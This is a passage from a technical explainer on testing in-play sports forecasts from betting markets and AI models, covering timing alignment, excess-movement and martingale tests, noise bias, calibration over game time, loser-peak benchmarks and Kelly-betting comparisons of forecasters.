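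At least part of this result has a simpler explanation. A market closes when the game ends, and nobody knows exactly when that will be. If a losing hockey team equalises near the end, the game goes to overtime and the market stays open, so trades made just before the equaliser are likely to fall outside the final ten minutes. The trades left in that group come disproportionately from games with no comeback, so even perfect prices would look too high for the losing team. Whelan grouped bets by the time since kick-off, which bettors knew when they placed them, so this problem cannot explain the late losses on Betfair.

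### Matching the clocks

Suppose an AI forecaster responds perfectly to every goal but receives the score 90 seconds late, and a tester compares it with the market every five minutes. About 30% of goals will fall in the last 90 seconds before a checkpoint, when the price has moved but the forecast hasn't. The response slope is 0 for those goals and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.7. The tester would report a substantial underreaction that was entirely due to the slow data feed. If the checkpoints were a minute apart, even a 15-second delay would reduce the average to 0.75.

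The same problem affects comparisons of accuracy. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* took goal times and Betfair prices from separate clocks, each accurate only to the minute. The paper therefore compared each forecast with the price two minutes later, by which time the market had reacted to 99% of goals in a sample of 100 matches. On the ranked probability score, where lower is better, Betfair scored 0.1281 and the best model 0.1325. With no shift, Betfair scored 0.1320, only slightly better than the model. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the unshifted prices miss some goals and the shifted ones can reflect up to two minutes of play that the models hadn't seen.

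Clock errors could also affect the result from Angelini and De Angelis. A slow market would produce prices that move too little and then catch up, but a constant lag between the price data and the play-by-play log would look much the same.

A tester can avoid most of these errors by saving exactly what the forecaster was told and when that information became public. The forecast should be compared with the first midpoint after the market reopens with offers on both sides. If another goal, card or penalty occurs before then, the tester should discard the comparison. If an AI system takes three minutes to answer, its forecast should be compared with the price when its information was cut off, not when the answer arrived. It also helps to repeat the analysis with the prices shifted by 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. An underreaction that disappears after a small shift is probably a timing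 error. Very short delays may be impossible to measure, since *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) could date Polymarket trades only to within a few seconds.

### When a gap counts against the model

An AI model might give the home team a 60% chance of winning shortly after a goal, when the market midpoint is 70%. If the model received only the score and the clock, the gap may reflect an injury or a run of good chances that bettors saw. Missing that information is a fault in the system as a whole if the aim is to forecast matches, but the gap is then a poor measure of how well the model responds to evidence. If the model was already ten points below the market before the goal, the gap may come from different estimates of how good the teams are.

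A gap between the model's probability and the market's is stronger evidence of underreaction if the model had the same information at the same time, agreed with the market before a goal, and fell behind only afterwards. The gap should also be wider than the difference between back and lay prices and any uncertainty from removing the margin. A repeated gap of ten points is good evidence of underreaction in a busy market in the middle of a match, but much weaker evidence in a market with few offers.

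The match results can then show whether the model or the market was right. If teams in this position win 70% of the time, it takes about 84 separate matches to rule out the model's 60% at two standard errors. If they win only 60% of the time, the market overreacted.

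## Testing whether forecasts move too much or too little

Models and market prices bring their own errors into a test, but a tester can find some updating errors without using either. If a forecaster's probabilities swing back and forth in match after match without getting any closer to certainty, the forecaster is probably overreacting, whatever the correct probabilities were. Augenblick and Rabin turned this idea into a test that compares two quantities:

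- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in probability along a path. A rise from 50% to 75% adds 0.25², or 0.0625.
- **Uncertainty reduction** is the fall in p(1−p) between two points on the path. The value of p(1−p) is 0.25 at 50%, 0.1875 at 75% and zero at 100%, so a rise from 50% to 75% also reduces uncertainty by 0.0625.

Excess movement is the movement in a forecaster's probabilities minus the reduction in their uncertainty. It averages zero for a Bayesian, is positive on average for a forecaster who overreacts, and is usually negative for one who underreacts.

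### Why the two are equal on average

Suppose a forecast changes from p to p′. The excess movement in that step is:

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)]

When we multiply this out, the p′² terms cancel and the rest simplifies to:

(2p − 1)(p − p′)

A Bayesian's forecasts form a martingale, so the average value of p′, given p, is p. The second factor therefore averages zero, and so does the product, because the first factor is fixed before the news arrives. Excess movement over a whole path is the sum of the excess movement in each step, so it also averages zero. The proof does not depend on the sport, the size of the news or how often the tester asks for a forecast.

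No uncertainty remains once the result is known, so a Bayesian's expected movement over a whole match equals the initial uncertainty, p(1−p), where p is the first forecast. This is 0.25 for a match that starts at 50% and 0.09 for one that starts at 90%.

By this formula, the test finds positive excess movement when forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%. This means that the next forecast tends to be lower than p when p is above 50%, and higher when p is below 50%.

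In the three-period game, a Bayesian's forecast moves by 25 points in each of the first two periods. Half of all games are then tied, and in those the forecast moves by 50 points in the last period. The expected movement is 0.0625 + 0.0625 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.25, as the proof requires. The forecasters in the next table differ only in the probability they give to the first scorer.

| Probability given to the first scorer | Expected movement | Excess movement |
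|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| 75% (correct) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 85% | 0.32 | +0.07 |
| 100% | 0.50 | +0.25 |

A forecast that is 10 points too high changes the average more than twice as much as one that is 10 points too low, because 2p − 1 is larger at 85% than at 65%. Underreaction cannot push the average below about −0.03 in this game, and a forecaster who ignores the first score has an average of exactly zero. Augenblick and Rabin find the same pattern in their model, where extreme underreaction produces only a small statistic. A result near zero is therefore weaker evidence against underreaction than against overreaction.

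Detecting either 10-point error at two standard errors would take about 25 games. Comparing the same forecasts with the final results would take about 75 games, because the result varies more than the next forecast does. The smaller number depends on the next forecast being correct, as it is in this example.

### Why one match is not enough

Excess movement in a single step can be far from zero even for a perfect forecaster. In a 2008 baseball game that Augenblick and Rabin describe, a home run tied the game for the San Diego Padres in the eighth inning, and the statistics website FanGraphs raised their chance of winning from 26.8% to 59.6%. Movement increased by 0.108 and uncertainty by 0.045, so the excess was about 0.15. Smaller negative values from the many times a losing team fails to score should balance such jumps.

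A Bayesian's forecasts can also move an unusual amount over a whole match, but very large total movement is unlikely. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian's forecasts starting at 50% have less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is about 1.31. Two swings between 10% and 90% would produce total movement of 1.28.

There is no useful lower limit on how much a forecast should move during a single match. If a football team leads 1–0, its probability of winning can climb to 100% in tiny steps as the clock runs down, with almost no movement. Forecasts move much more in matches where the other team equalises late, and this makes up for the low movement in the quiet matches. A tester who saw only the quiet matches would wrongly conclude that the forecaster underreacts.

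A tester should average excess movement over many matches and divide the average by its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin suggest doing this only if total movement in the data is at least 3, which takes about 12 matches that start at 50%. That may not be enough when the news is very strong. In their simulations with 30 paths and signals that multiplied or divided the odds by 19, the test wrongly rejected a perfect Bayesian 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 100 paths, the rate was 5%. A test on a few dozen football matches with several late goals could have the same problem.

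For football, the tester can calculate movement and uncertainty reduction separately for a home win, a draw and an away win, then add the results. The method doesn't work for a forecast of the final margin unless the forecaster also states how uncertain that forecast is. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far it can reasonably move, but a margin has no such limits.

### People, an algorithm and a betting market

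In a 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin apply the test to three sets of forecasts. They divide average movement by average uncertainty reduction. A Bayesian should score about 1, and a score of 1.2 means 20% too much movement. The version published in 2021 uses the same three kinds of data.

The first set has 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers could update whenever they liked, and were paid for taking part but not for accuracy. Their forecasts scored 1.20. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23, or 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average.

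Overreaction could explain these results, but careless answers would also add movement, and the same people may be careless all year. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that random errors could explain all the excess movement only if the errors had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%. They consider that implausibly large for a reporting error.

The second set comes from FanGraphs, which estimates each baseball team's chance of winning after every play from past games in a similar state. In 11,753 games from 2006 to 2010, its forecasts scored 0.931, meaning they moved about 7% too little, and the difference from 1 was far too large to be chance. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the relationship between the state of a game and its result may have changed over the ten years of data used for the estimates. The algorithm might also use a fact at one point in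 the game and leave it out later.

Like the basketball model that averages in the pre-game probability, FanGraphs could therefore make a correct forecaster seem to overreact.

The third set has prices from 286,257 sporting events on Betfair between 2006 and 2014, taken from the first trade in each minute of play. Their score was 1.046, which fell to 1.012 after excluding trades smaller than 1% of the average size. With those trades excluded, the scores by sport were 0.99 for basketball, 1.01 for football, 1.02 for baseball, 1.04 for ice hockey and 1.16 for American football. The prices were therefore close to passing on average, except in American football, where the score was still 1.07 after excluding trades smaller than 10% of the average size.

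The small excess across all trades may come from random variation in prices rather than from changes in bettors' opinions. It averages 0.00036 per step, which variation of only 1.3 percentage points in each price would produce. Trades that alternate between the back and lay prices could account for part of that variation.

### Other tests of the same property

The excess-movement test is one of a family of tests that multiply p − p′, the difference between successive forecasts, by a quantity known before the news. If forecasts form a martingale, the product averages zero. The excess-movement test multiplies by 2p − 1. Multiplying by 1 tests whether forecasts drift up or down overall. Multiplying by the previous change tests for autocorrelation, or whether changes tend to continue or reverse.

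Augenblick and Rabin compared these tests on simulated forecasters who started at 50% and received a long series of signals that each multiplied or divided the odds by 3. The table shows how often each test, using 100 paths, rejected the forecaster as non-Bayesian.

| Simulated forecaster | Excess movement | Autocorrelation | Overall drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect Bayesian | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Changes log-odds 15% too little | 63% | 14% | 8% |
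| Changes log-odds 20% too much | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Keeps only 95% of its previous log-odds at each step | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Starts at 60% instead of 50%, then updates correctly | 6% | 6% | 52% |

Excess movement was much better at detecting errors in updating, and only the drift test detected a wrong starting forecast well. The simulation somewhat favours excess movement, because all three updating errors affect how strongly forecasts return to 50%. Augenblick and Rabin expect autocorrelation to work better if a forecaster overreacts to each piece of news and corrects itself at the next checkpoint.

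He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use a regression instead, and apply it to language models. They fit a straight line that predicts the change in a forecast from its current level:

change = intercept + slope × current forecast

The slope should be zero for a Bayesian. A negative slope means that high forecasts tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, which suggests overreaction. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further.

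In the three-period game, a forecaster who gives the first scorer an 85% chance will on average lower that forecast by 10 points in the next period, and raise a forecast of 15% by 10 points. The slope is −0.2/0.7, or −0.29. For the forecaster who gives 65%, the slope is +0.2/0.3, or +0.67. The underreaction therefore looks larger than the overreaction, which is the opposite of the result from excess movement.

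Yet the two tests use nearly the same information. When forecasts average 50%, excess movement per step is −2 × the slope × the variance of the forecasts. The 65% forecaster's steeper slope has less effect on excess movement because its forecasts are less spread out.

A positive slope shows that future changes in the forecast were predictable, but not why. He and colleagues interpret it as belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update in favour of existing opinions regardless of the evidence. The forecaster who gives 65% produces a positive slope without this tendency, because it gave the first score too little weight and then moved to the correct probability after the second period.

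Martingale tests can also detect errors that an ordinary calibration check misses. Suppose a forecaster remembers only the latest period of the three-period game and gives 75% to whichever team scored in it. The forecasts are calibrated after each period, because the team that scores in any one period wins the game 75% of the time. But if Red scores first and Blue equalises, Red's probability drops from 75% to 25%. The forecaster's expected movement over the game is 0.375, which is 50% too high.

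### Errors that the tests miss

A step that starts from 50% always has zero excess movement, because the factor 2p − 1 is zero. If two equal teams are playing and one scores, the forecaster could move to 60% or 99%, and excess movement for that step would be zero either way. An overreaction or underreaction to the goal can show up only in later steps. To test the response to a first goal, a tester should therefore include matches with a clear favourite or use a different test.

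Opposite errors can also cancel out. If a forecaster in the three-period game gave the first scorer 85% in 30% of games and 65% in the rest, its average excess movement would be zero. Augenblick and Rabin report a similar pattern in the Betfair data, where prices moved too much early in events and too little later. A tester can look for cancelling errors by calculating the statistic separately for different stages or types of match, but should choose the groups before seeing the results.

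Different errors can also produce similar amounts of movement. The forecaster who gives 85% to the first scorer has an expected movement of 0.32. The forecaster from the base-rate neglect example, which halves its existing log-odds at each update, has an expected movement of 0.30 if it also recognises when a team can no longer be caught. The test shows that both move too much but can't distinguish overreaction from forgetting. Small amounts of forgetting have a surprisingly large effect. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulation with 20 signals, losing 5% of the existing log-odds at each step produced 14% too much movement, while overweighting each signal by 5% produced only 5% too much.

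A forecaster that overreacts to evidence and one that forgets earlier evidence both move more than a Bayesian would. Overreacting also makes a forecaster too certain, while forgetting eventually makes it less certain than it should be. To tell the two errors apart, the tester needs an estimate of the correct probabilities.

The test's most serious gap is that a forecaster can pass it while ignoring the match. The forecaster who gives Red 50% until the final whistle moves only once, by 50 points, when the result arrives. This adds exactly the 0.25 that a Bayesian would expect. Augenblick and Rabin point out that missing a signal isn't necessarily irrational, since the forecaster may not have seen it. But if the tester supplied the score, ignoring it is an error.

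As with the calibration check, catching this requires a test that uses the score. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the stronger form of the martingale condition needed for such a test, which is that nothing the forecaster has already observed should predict the direction of its next change. For a forecaster that never moves, the tester has to look at the final error, which is the result (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Red wins 75% of the games in which it scores first, so a forecaster stuck at 50% has an average error of +0.25 in those games. About 12 such games would be enough to detect an error that large at two standard errors.

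The same method works with any fact in the information set at the checkpoint, such as the time left, a red card or the odds before the match. The tester can regress the final errors on several of these facts at once, and a Bayesian's errors should be unrelated to all of them.

### Random variation in the answers

An AI model may give 72% and then 78% when asked twice with the same information. This variation looks like overreaction, because a forecast that is too high by chance will usually be lower next time.

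Suppose each answer is the model's underlying forecast plus a random error e, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. If the errors are independent, the measured excess movement for one step is:

(2p + 2e − 1)(p + e − p′ − e′)

The error e appears in both factors, so the product contains 2e², which averages 2s². The other terms involving errors average zero. Random variation therefore adds an average of 2s² to every step, including the last one, where the result replaces p′ + e′.

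With a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the bias is 0.0018 per step, or 0.036 over 20 steps. In a match that starts at 50%, this would make a perfect Bayesian appear to move about 14% too much. Asking more often increases the total bias, which would reach 0.162 over 90 steps, or about 65% of the expected movement.

Augenblick and Rabin derived the same 2s² but found a smaller effect in a simulation with 20 signals. Errors with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points at a forecast of 50% raised the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction by only 2.2%, mainly because the errors shrank as forecasts approached 0% or 100%. An AI model's answers may also vary less near certainty, which a tester can check by repeating the question. Rounding matters less and can bias the ratio in either direction. Rounding the simulated forecasts to the nearest 5% produced ratios from 0.986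 to 1.050, depending on the strength of the signals.

Random variation in the forecasts also biases the regression slope, because a forecast that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one. A Bayesian's slope should be zero, but the measured slope is −s²/(V + s²), where V is the variance of the underlying forecasts and s² is the variance of the random errors. If the underlying forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the measured slope is −0.022.

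Akke and colleagues confirmed both biases by adding random errors to the beliefs of a simulated Bayesian. With these errors, the Bayesian had an average slope of −0.035 and excess movement of 0.024 per step, so it appeared to overreact on both measures. They correct the slope by using the previous forecast to isolate the part of the current one that isn't random error, and they correct excess movement by estimating the random variation from how often successive changes reverse each other. After these corrections, both measures were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

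The correction to excess movement can be used to check whether a forecaster is Bayesian, but it can hide real overreaction because overreaction also causes reversals. In the three-period game, the forecaster who gives 85% to the first scorer raises that team's probability by 35 points and then lowers it by 10 points on average. The correction for the second step would be 2 × 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.07, which equals this forecaster's entire excess movement.

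A tester who can repeat the question has a better option. At each checkpoint, the model answers twice in separate sessions, with the same information and no access to the other answer. Call the two answers a and b, and let c be an answer from the next checkpoint, or the result if the match is over. Excess movement for the step is then:

(2a − 1)(b − c)

The random errors in a and b are independent, so their product averages zero and the 2s² term disappears. The average is the excess movement of the underlying forecasts, whether or not the model is Bayesian. The tester can make fuller use of the data by swapping a and b and averaging the two results.

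Suppose the model answers 72% and 78% at one checkpoint, then 70% at the next. The ordinary formula gives 0.0088 with the first answer and 0.0448 with the second, an average of 0.0268. Using one answer in each factor gives 0.0352 and 0.0112, an average of 0.0232. The averages differ by 0.0036, the square of the six-point gap between the answers. Averaged over many checkpoints, the squared gap is 2s², so it also estimates how much the model's answers vary.

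The tester can also use the same two answers to correct the regression slope, by dividing the covariance of a and c − b by the covariance of a and b. The random errors again drop out on average.

Augenblick and Rabin argue that large random changes in someone's real beliefs are a fault the test should detect. This view is reasonable for an AI forecaster too, since a user who asks only once gets the random error along with the forecast. Averaging several answers reduces random variation but not a consistent tendency to overreact to goals, so the two problems need different remedies. Comparing two answers also can't reveal an error they share, such as when a misleading phrase in the match report pushes both too high.

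## Calibration and scoring over the course of an event

Tests of movement mainly measure how a forecaster's probabilities change. A tester with the results of several hundred games can also check the probabilities against what happened. The simplest way is to check calibration at a single moment, such as half-time.

### Calibration at fixed times

In *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction*, Yeh, Rice and Dubin (2020) check calibration throughout the game, using the forecasts that ESPN published during 1,213 NBA games in the 2018–19 season. At each moment, they rank the games by the home team's forecast probability of winning and split them into ten groups of equal size. They then compare the median forecast in each group with the share of games the home team won.

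Equal-sized groups of forecasts work better than fixed ranges such as 40–50%, because forecasts spread out as a game goes on. Andrew Gelman's *The New York Knicks and the martingale property of calibrated probability forecasts* simulates games between equal teams. The win probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100% at half-time and bunched near 0% and 100% later. The even spread at half-time follows from Stern's formula. At that point, the lead has the same standard deviation as the change in the lead during the second half, so the number inside Φ has a standard normal distribution. Applying Φ to a number with that distribution gives values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

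For each group, Yeh and his co-authors calculate a 95% interval for the home team's true win rate, widened to allow for ten comparisons. The upper ends of these intervals, joined across all groups and moments, form one surface over game time and forecast probability, and the lower ends form another. The forecasts pass if they lie between the two surfaces everywhere. Since surfaces are hard to read, the paper also plots the smallest gap between the forecasts and each surface at every moment, to show when a forecaster is going wrong.

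ESPN's forecasts looked well calibrated throughout, including those above 99.5% or below 0.5%, which the paper checks separately. The home team won 553 of the 555 games in which ESPN at some point gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning, and one of the 343 in which ESPN at some point gave it less than 0.5%.

The check isn't very sensitive, however. Each group has about 121 games, so an interval near 50% extends about 12 percentage points in each direction. If teams given a 50% chance at half-time really won 60% of the time, the check would usually miss the error. A constant forecast of 59.3%, the home teams' win rate over the previous ten years, also passed the check.

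Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, ran a similar check on many more games. They took ESPN's forecasts at 20 moments in regulation time from 8,265 NBA games and 1,848 NFL games between 2018 and 2024. After allowing for the number of comparisons, the forecasts were clearly wrong in only 2 of 196 NBA groups and 8 of 197 NFL groups. Nearly all of these groups contained late-game forecasts close to 0% or 100%.

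The typical (root-mean-square) gap between forecasts and results was 2.7 percentage points in the NBA groups. With roughly 830 games in each group, chance alone should produce a gap of at most about 1.7 points. ESPN's NBA forecasts therefore probably had small errors at many stages of the game, none large enough to stand out in a single group.

Both papers draw a straight line between successive forecasts, which uses the later forecast before it exists. This does little harm when ESPN updates every few seconds, and Pipping-Gamón and Wyner got similar results by carrying the last forecast forward. But if an AI forecaster answers every ten minutes, a straight line would start to reflect a goal several minutes before it was scored, so the tester should carry the last answer forward instead.

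Forecasts can be well calibrated at every fixed time without being calibrated as a sequence. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, call a sequence calibrated only if each forecast equals the chance of the outcome given that forecast and all the earlier ones. They prove that this holds exactly when the forecasts, followed by the result, form a martingale.

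The forecaster that remembers only the latest period of the toy game fails this stricter test. Among games where it gives Red 75% after two periods, Red wins all of those where it also gave Red 75% after the first period, but only half of those where it gave Red 25%. A tester can find this fault by grouping games by both the current and previous forecasts.

Wilkinson and Ferro's definition lets a forecaster ignore information, as long as it never drops information it has already used. The constant 59.3% forecast therefore passes, like the constant 50% forecast in the toy game, unless the tester splits the games by score.

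### One game, one result

Once simultaneous events are merged, Yeh's data contain almost 397,000 updates but only 1,213 results, so many updates share the same result. This limits win-probability models, and it is a problem for calibration tests too.

Suppose a forecaster gives the home team a 50% chance at each of 300 updates in 100 games, and the home team wins 58 of them. With 100 results, the standard error is 5 points, so 58 wins is consistent with a 50% chance. Counting the 30,000 updates as separate results would give a standard error of 0.3 points and wrongly suggest that the forecasts were badly miscalibrated.

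The overlap is smaller when forecasts respond to the game, but it is still large. For a correct forecaster, the correlation between the final errors at two checkpoints is:

√(average p(1−p) at the later checkpoint ÷ average p(1−p) at the earlier one)

In the toy game, the average is 0.1875 after one period and 0.125 after two, which gives a correlation of 0.82. The second checkpoint adds some evidence about the forecaster, but much less than a second game would.

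The usual remedy is to treat the game as the unit, either by calculating one number per game or by resampling whole games, with all their updates, to measure uncertainty. This works for testing a fixed set of forecasts but is less reliable for measuring the uncertainty in a win-probability model trained on past games. When Brill and colleagues resampled whole games instead of plays, their nominal 90% intervals still contained the true probability only 71% of the time.

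Games can also depend on one another because the same teams keep playing. A model that overrates one team will make related errors in all of that team's games. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner therefore resample teams within each season and weight each game by how often its two teams were drawn. In simulated seasons where the forecasts were correct but games involving the same team had related results, a test using this method at the 5% level rejected the forecasts at most 4.4% of the time.

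### Which forecaster scores better, and when

Yeh and his co-authors compare two forecasters by calculating the difference between their average Brier scores at each moment of the game, with a confidence interval. If the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two forecasts is d, the standard error of the difference is at most d/√N, where N is the number of games. If one forecaster is exactly right, its average score is better by d². Separating the two by two standard errors can therefore take up to 4/d² games. That is 400 games if the forecasts are typically 10 percentage points apart, and 1,600 if they are 5 points apart, which is more than the 1,230 games of an NBA regular season.

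The paper also tests whether the two forecasters differ over the whole game. The test squares the difference between their forecasting scores at each moment and adds up the squares, so that one forecaster's advantage in the first half can't cancel the other's in the second. Simulations compared a model that used both the game score and the teams' strength with one that used only the game score. At the 5% significance level, the test detected the difference 38% of the time with 100 games and 98% with 500. When the two forecasters were equally good, it wrongly found a difference less than 5% of the time.

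ESPN's forecasts were significantly better than those from models that used only the teams' pre-game strength, only the score, or only which team was leading, but not significantly better than those from a simple logistic regression on pre-game strength and the score difference. The regression had a slightly better Brier score for most of the game, and ESPN was ahead only in the final moments.

The regression used ESPN's own pre-game forecast to measure team strength, so the comparison tests what ESPN added during the game, such as information on possession and fouls. A small benefit from this information could easily have gone undetected. If the information typically moved the forecast by 3 points, detecting the benefit could take up to about 4,400 games.

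### How close should the loser have come?

In game 4 of the 2026 NBA Finals, ESPN gave the San Antonio Spurs a 99.6% chance of beating the New York Knicks, and the Spurs lost. People pick out the 99.6% only after they know that it was the Spurs' peak and that the Spurs lost, so it is wrong to treat the collapse as evidence of a bad forecast or to excuse it as the one time in 250 that a team with a 0.4% chance comes back. It is better to ask how often the losing side should have reached a given probability at some point in the game.

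For forecasts that move without jumps, the answer is surprisingly simple. Suppose a team starts with probability p, and x is some higher probability, such as 90%. If the team wins, its probability must pass x on the way to 100%. If it never reaches x, it loses. Imagine stopping each game when the team first reaches x, or at the end if it never does. The probability at that moment is either x or 0. Because the forecasts form a martingale, its average must equal the starting value:

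p = x × P(team reaches x)

So the team reaches x in p/x of games. Because the forecasts are correct, it loses a fraction 1−x of those games. The chance that it reaches x and loses is therefore p(1−x)/x.

The opponent starts at 1−p, so its chance of reaching x and losing is (1−p)(1−x)/x. Both teams may reach x in the same game, but only one can lose, so we can add the two chances without counting any game twice:

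P(loser's peak ≥ x) = (1−x)/x = 1/x − 1

The eventual loser's win probability should have reached x in a fraction (1−x)/x of games, regardless of the starting probabilities, provided x is at least as high as the favourite's. That fraction is a third for 75%, 11.1% for 90%, 5.3% for 95% and 1.0% for 99%. An NBA regular season should therefore include about 12 games in which the loser reached 99%. For x between the two teams' starting probabilities, the fraction is (1−p)/x, where p is the favourite's starting probability.

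The starting probability matters again if we look only at one team's defeats. The team should have reached 90% at some point in 11% of the defeats it started at 50%, and in 44% of those it started at 80%.

Real forecasts jump and appear only at intervals, so high peaks are rarer than the formula gives. In the toy game, the team that scores first goes to 75% and then loses a quarter of the time, so the loser reaches 75% in 25% of games, compared with 33% under the formula. The formula assumes that every winner passes through 75% and might fall back from there, but when the game is tied, the winner jumps from 50% straight to 100%.

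The formula is therefore an upper limit for real forecasts. Gelman simulated 100,000 games and found that the eventual loser's win probability passed 99% in 0.72% of them with ten updates a minute, and in 0.84% with fifty. In the post, he guessed that continuous updating would give about 0.85% and doubted that the result is a universal property of martingales. The formula gives 1.01%, and it holds for any correct forecasts that move continuously.

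When an event has three possible results, as in football, it is easier to check how low the probability of the actual result fell. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner show that if all three results start at a probability of x or higher, the probability of the actual result should fall to x or below in at most 2x/(1−x) of matches. For example, it should fall to 10% or less in at most about 22% of matches.

### Too many near misses in the NBA

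Pipping-Gamón and Wyner compared this benchmark with ESPN's forecasts for 1,848 NFL games and 8,276 NBA games. They converted each loser's peak into a score between 0 and 1 that accounts for the favourite's starting probability. If the benchmark were exact, 5% of games would score 0.95 or higher. In most games, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a peak of 95.2%.

In the NFL, 4.5% of games were in this top 5%, and the overall test found no departure from the benchmark (p = 0.74). In the NBA, 6.3% of games were in the top 5%, an excess of 1.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3), and 12.7% were in the top 10%. The overall test clearly rejected the benchmark for the NBA (p < 0.001). Gaps between updates can't explain the NBA excess, because they make high peaks rarer. Obvious mistakes in the data can't explain it either. ESPN's feed wrongly gave the eventual loser 100% in 16 NBA games, but removing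 those games made almost no difference.

Even the most extreme NBA peaks may have been too common. The NBA's figure in the top 1% was 1.1%. ESPN typically published 466 updates per NBA game, or about ten a minute, and at that rate Gelman's simulated correct forecaster passed 99% in only 0.72% of games.

The largest excess in the NBA was 9.7 percentage points. It must have occurred at less extreme peaks, because the excess was only 2.7 points in the top 10%. When the loser's peak is below the favourite's starting probability, the benchmark depends on that starting probability. Errors in ESPN's pre-game forecasts may therefore have contributed to the overall rejection.

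This test can't detect a forecaster who reacts too little. Someone who never moves from 50% never gives a loser a high probability, so they easily stay within the limit. For the same reason, it is a weak test of an AI system that gives only five or six forecasts per match.

### The first time a forecast passes 95%

A related test avoids the problem with jumps. The tester finds the first moment when a team's probability reaches at least 95%, and compares the forecast at that moment with how often such teams win. If the probability jumps from 90% to 98%, the test uses 98%. Unlike the peak, the tester can identify this moment without knowing what happens later, so a correct forecaster should be calibrated there. The table gives Pipping-Gamón and Wyner's results.

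| First forecast at or above | NFL: implied losses | NFL: actual losses | NBA: implied losses | NBA: actual losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.6% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 3.3% | 4.6% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

NBA teams that had just reached a 95% forecast chance of winning lost about one and a half times as often as the forecasts implied, a gap of 2.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.4 to 3.2). The NFL's gap at 95% could be due to chance (−0.2 to 2.9), but its gap at 99% is harder to attribute to chance (0.2 to 2.2).

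Overreaction would produce this pattern, but so would random error, because the test selects moments when the error happened to be high. Suppose a team's true chance stays at 92% for ten checkpoints, while the forecasts vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average forecast is correct at every checkpoint. But there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten forecasts will be above 95%, and the first one above that level will average 96.6%. That average implies that 3.4% of these teams lose, when 8% do.

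ESPN updates its NBA forecasts more than twice as often as its NFL forecasts, so random errors have more chances to push an NBA forecast across the threshold. This may account for some of the difference between the leagues. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner say the model, the information it uses and the way ESPN publishes the forecasts could all contribute, but they don't settle on a cause. Random variation in an AI model's answers would cause the same problem unless the tester averaged several answers at each checkpoint.

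### Why the order of updates matters

Calibration tests can show that a forecaster is wrong, but people often want to know which of two forecasters is better. The common way to compare them is to average each one's Brier or log score over every update. Beuoy (2026) gives an example in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* where this average misses something important. Bob and Alice forecast a basketball game that the home team wins.

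| Checkpoint | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 80% | 50% |
| After the first quarter | 50% | 50% |
| Half-time | 50% | 80% |
| After the third quarter | 80% | 80% |

Alice and Bob each forecast 80% twice and 50% twice, so both have an average Brier score of 0.145. But Alice was at 50% before Bob came down to it, and at 80% before Bob went up to it. Reordering the forecasts would not change the average.

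A score averaged over updates also depends on how often the feed publishes them. If it publishes many during the fouls and timeouts at the end of a close game, those few minutes can dominate the score. Averaging over game time, as Yeh's whole-game test does, avoids this but still ignores the order of the forecasts.

### Betting the forecasters against each other

Beuoy's alternative is to have the forecasters bet against each other throughout the game. Each follows the Kelly criterion, a rule that chooses the bet with the highest expected logarithm of wealth. If Bob and Alice start with half of the money each, they can agree on odds that imply a probability of 65%, the average of their forecasts. A Kelly bettor then arranges to hold the following amounts:

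- **If the home team wins:** wealth × own probability ÷ market probability
- **If the home team loses:** wealth × (1 − own probability) ÷ (1 − market probability)

Bob would hold 61.5% of the money (0.5 × 0.80/0.65) if the home team won and 28.6% (0.5 × 0.20/0.35) if it lost. Alice would hold the rest.

After the first quarter, Alice and Bob both say 50%, so that becomes the market probability. Bob's bets are now worth 45%, the average of 61.5% and 28.6%. He bought at 65% and the price has fallen to 50%. Since the two now agree, they cancel their bets at this price, leaving Bob with 45% and Alice with 55% whatever happens next.

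At half-time Alice goes up to 80% and Bob stays at 50%. The market probability is their average weighted by wealth, 0.45 × 50% + 0.55 × 80%, or about 66%. This time Bob bets against the home team, and would hold 34% of the money if it won and 67% if it lost. When Bob joins Alice at 80% after the third quarter, his position is worth 0.8 × 34% + 0.2 × 67%, or 41% of the money, and Alice's is worth the other 59%. They agree again, so they cancel their bets, and the result of the game no longer affects how much money either of them has.

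In this example, the forecasters had no open bets when they next disagreed. The general procedure at each checkpoint follows. In it, p is a forecaster's probability, and W and L are the shares of the money the forecaster would hold, given its current bets, if the home team won or lost.

1. Find the market probability m at which all the bets balance. It equals the sum of p × L over all forecasters, divided by 1 minus the sum of p × (W − L).
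2. Value each forecaster's current bets at that probability, which gives mW + (1−m)L.
3. Use this value as the forecaster's wealth in the two Kelly formulas to find the new W and L.

After the last checkpoint, the forecasters receive W or L according to the result, and can carry the money into the next game.

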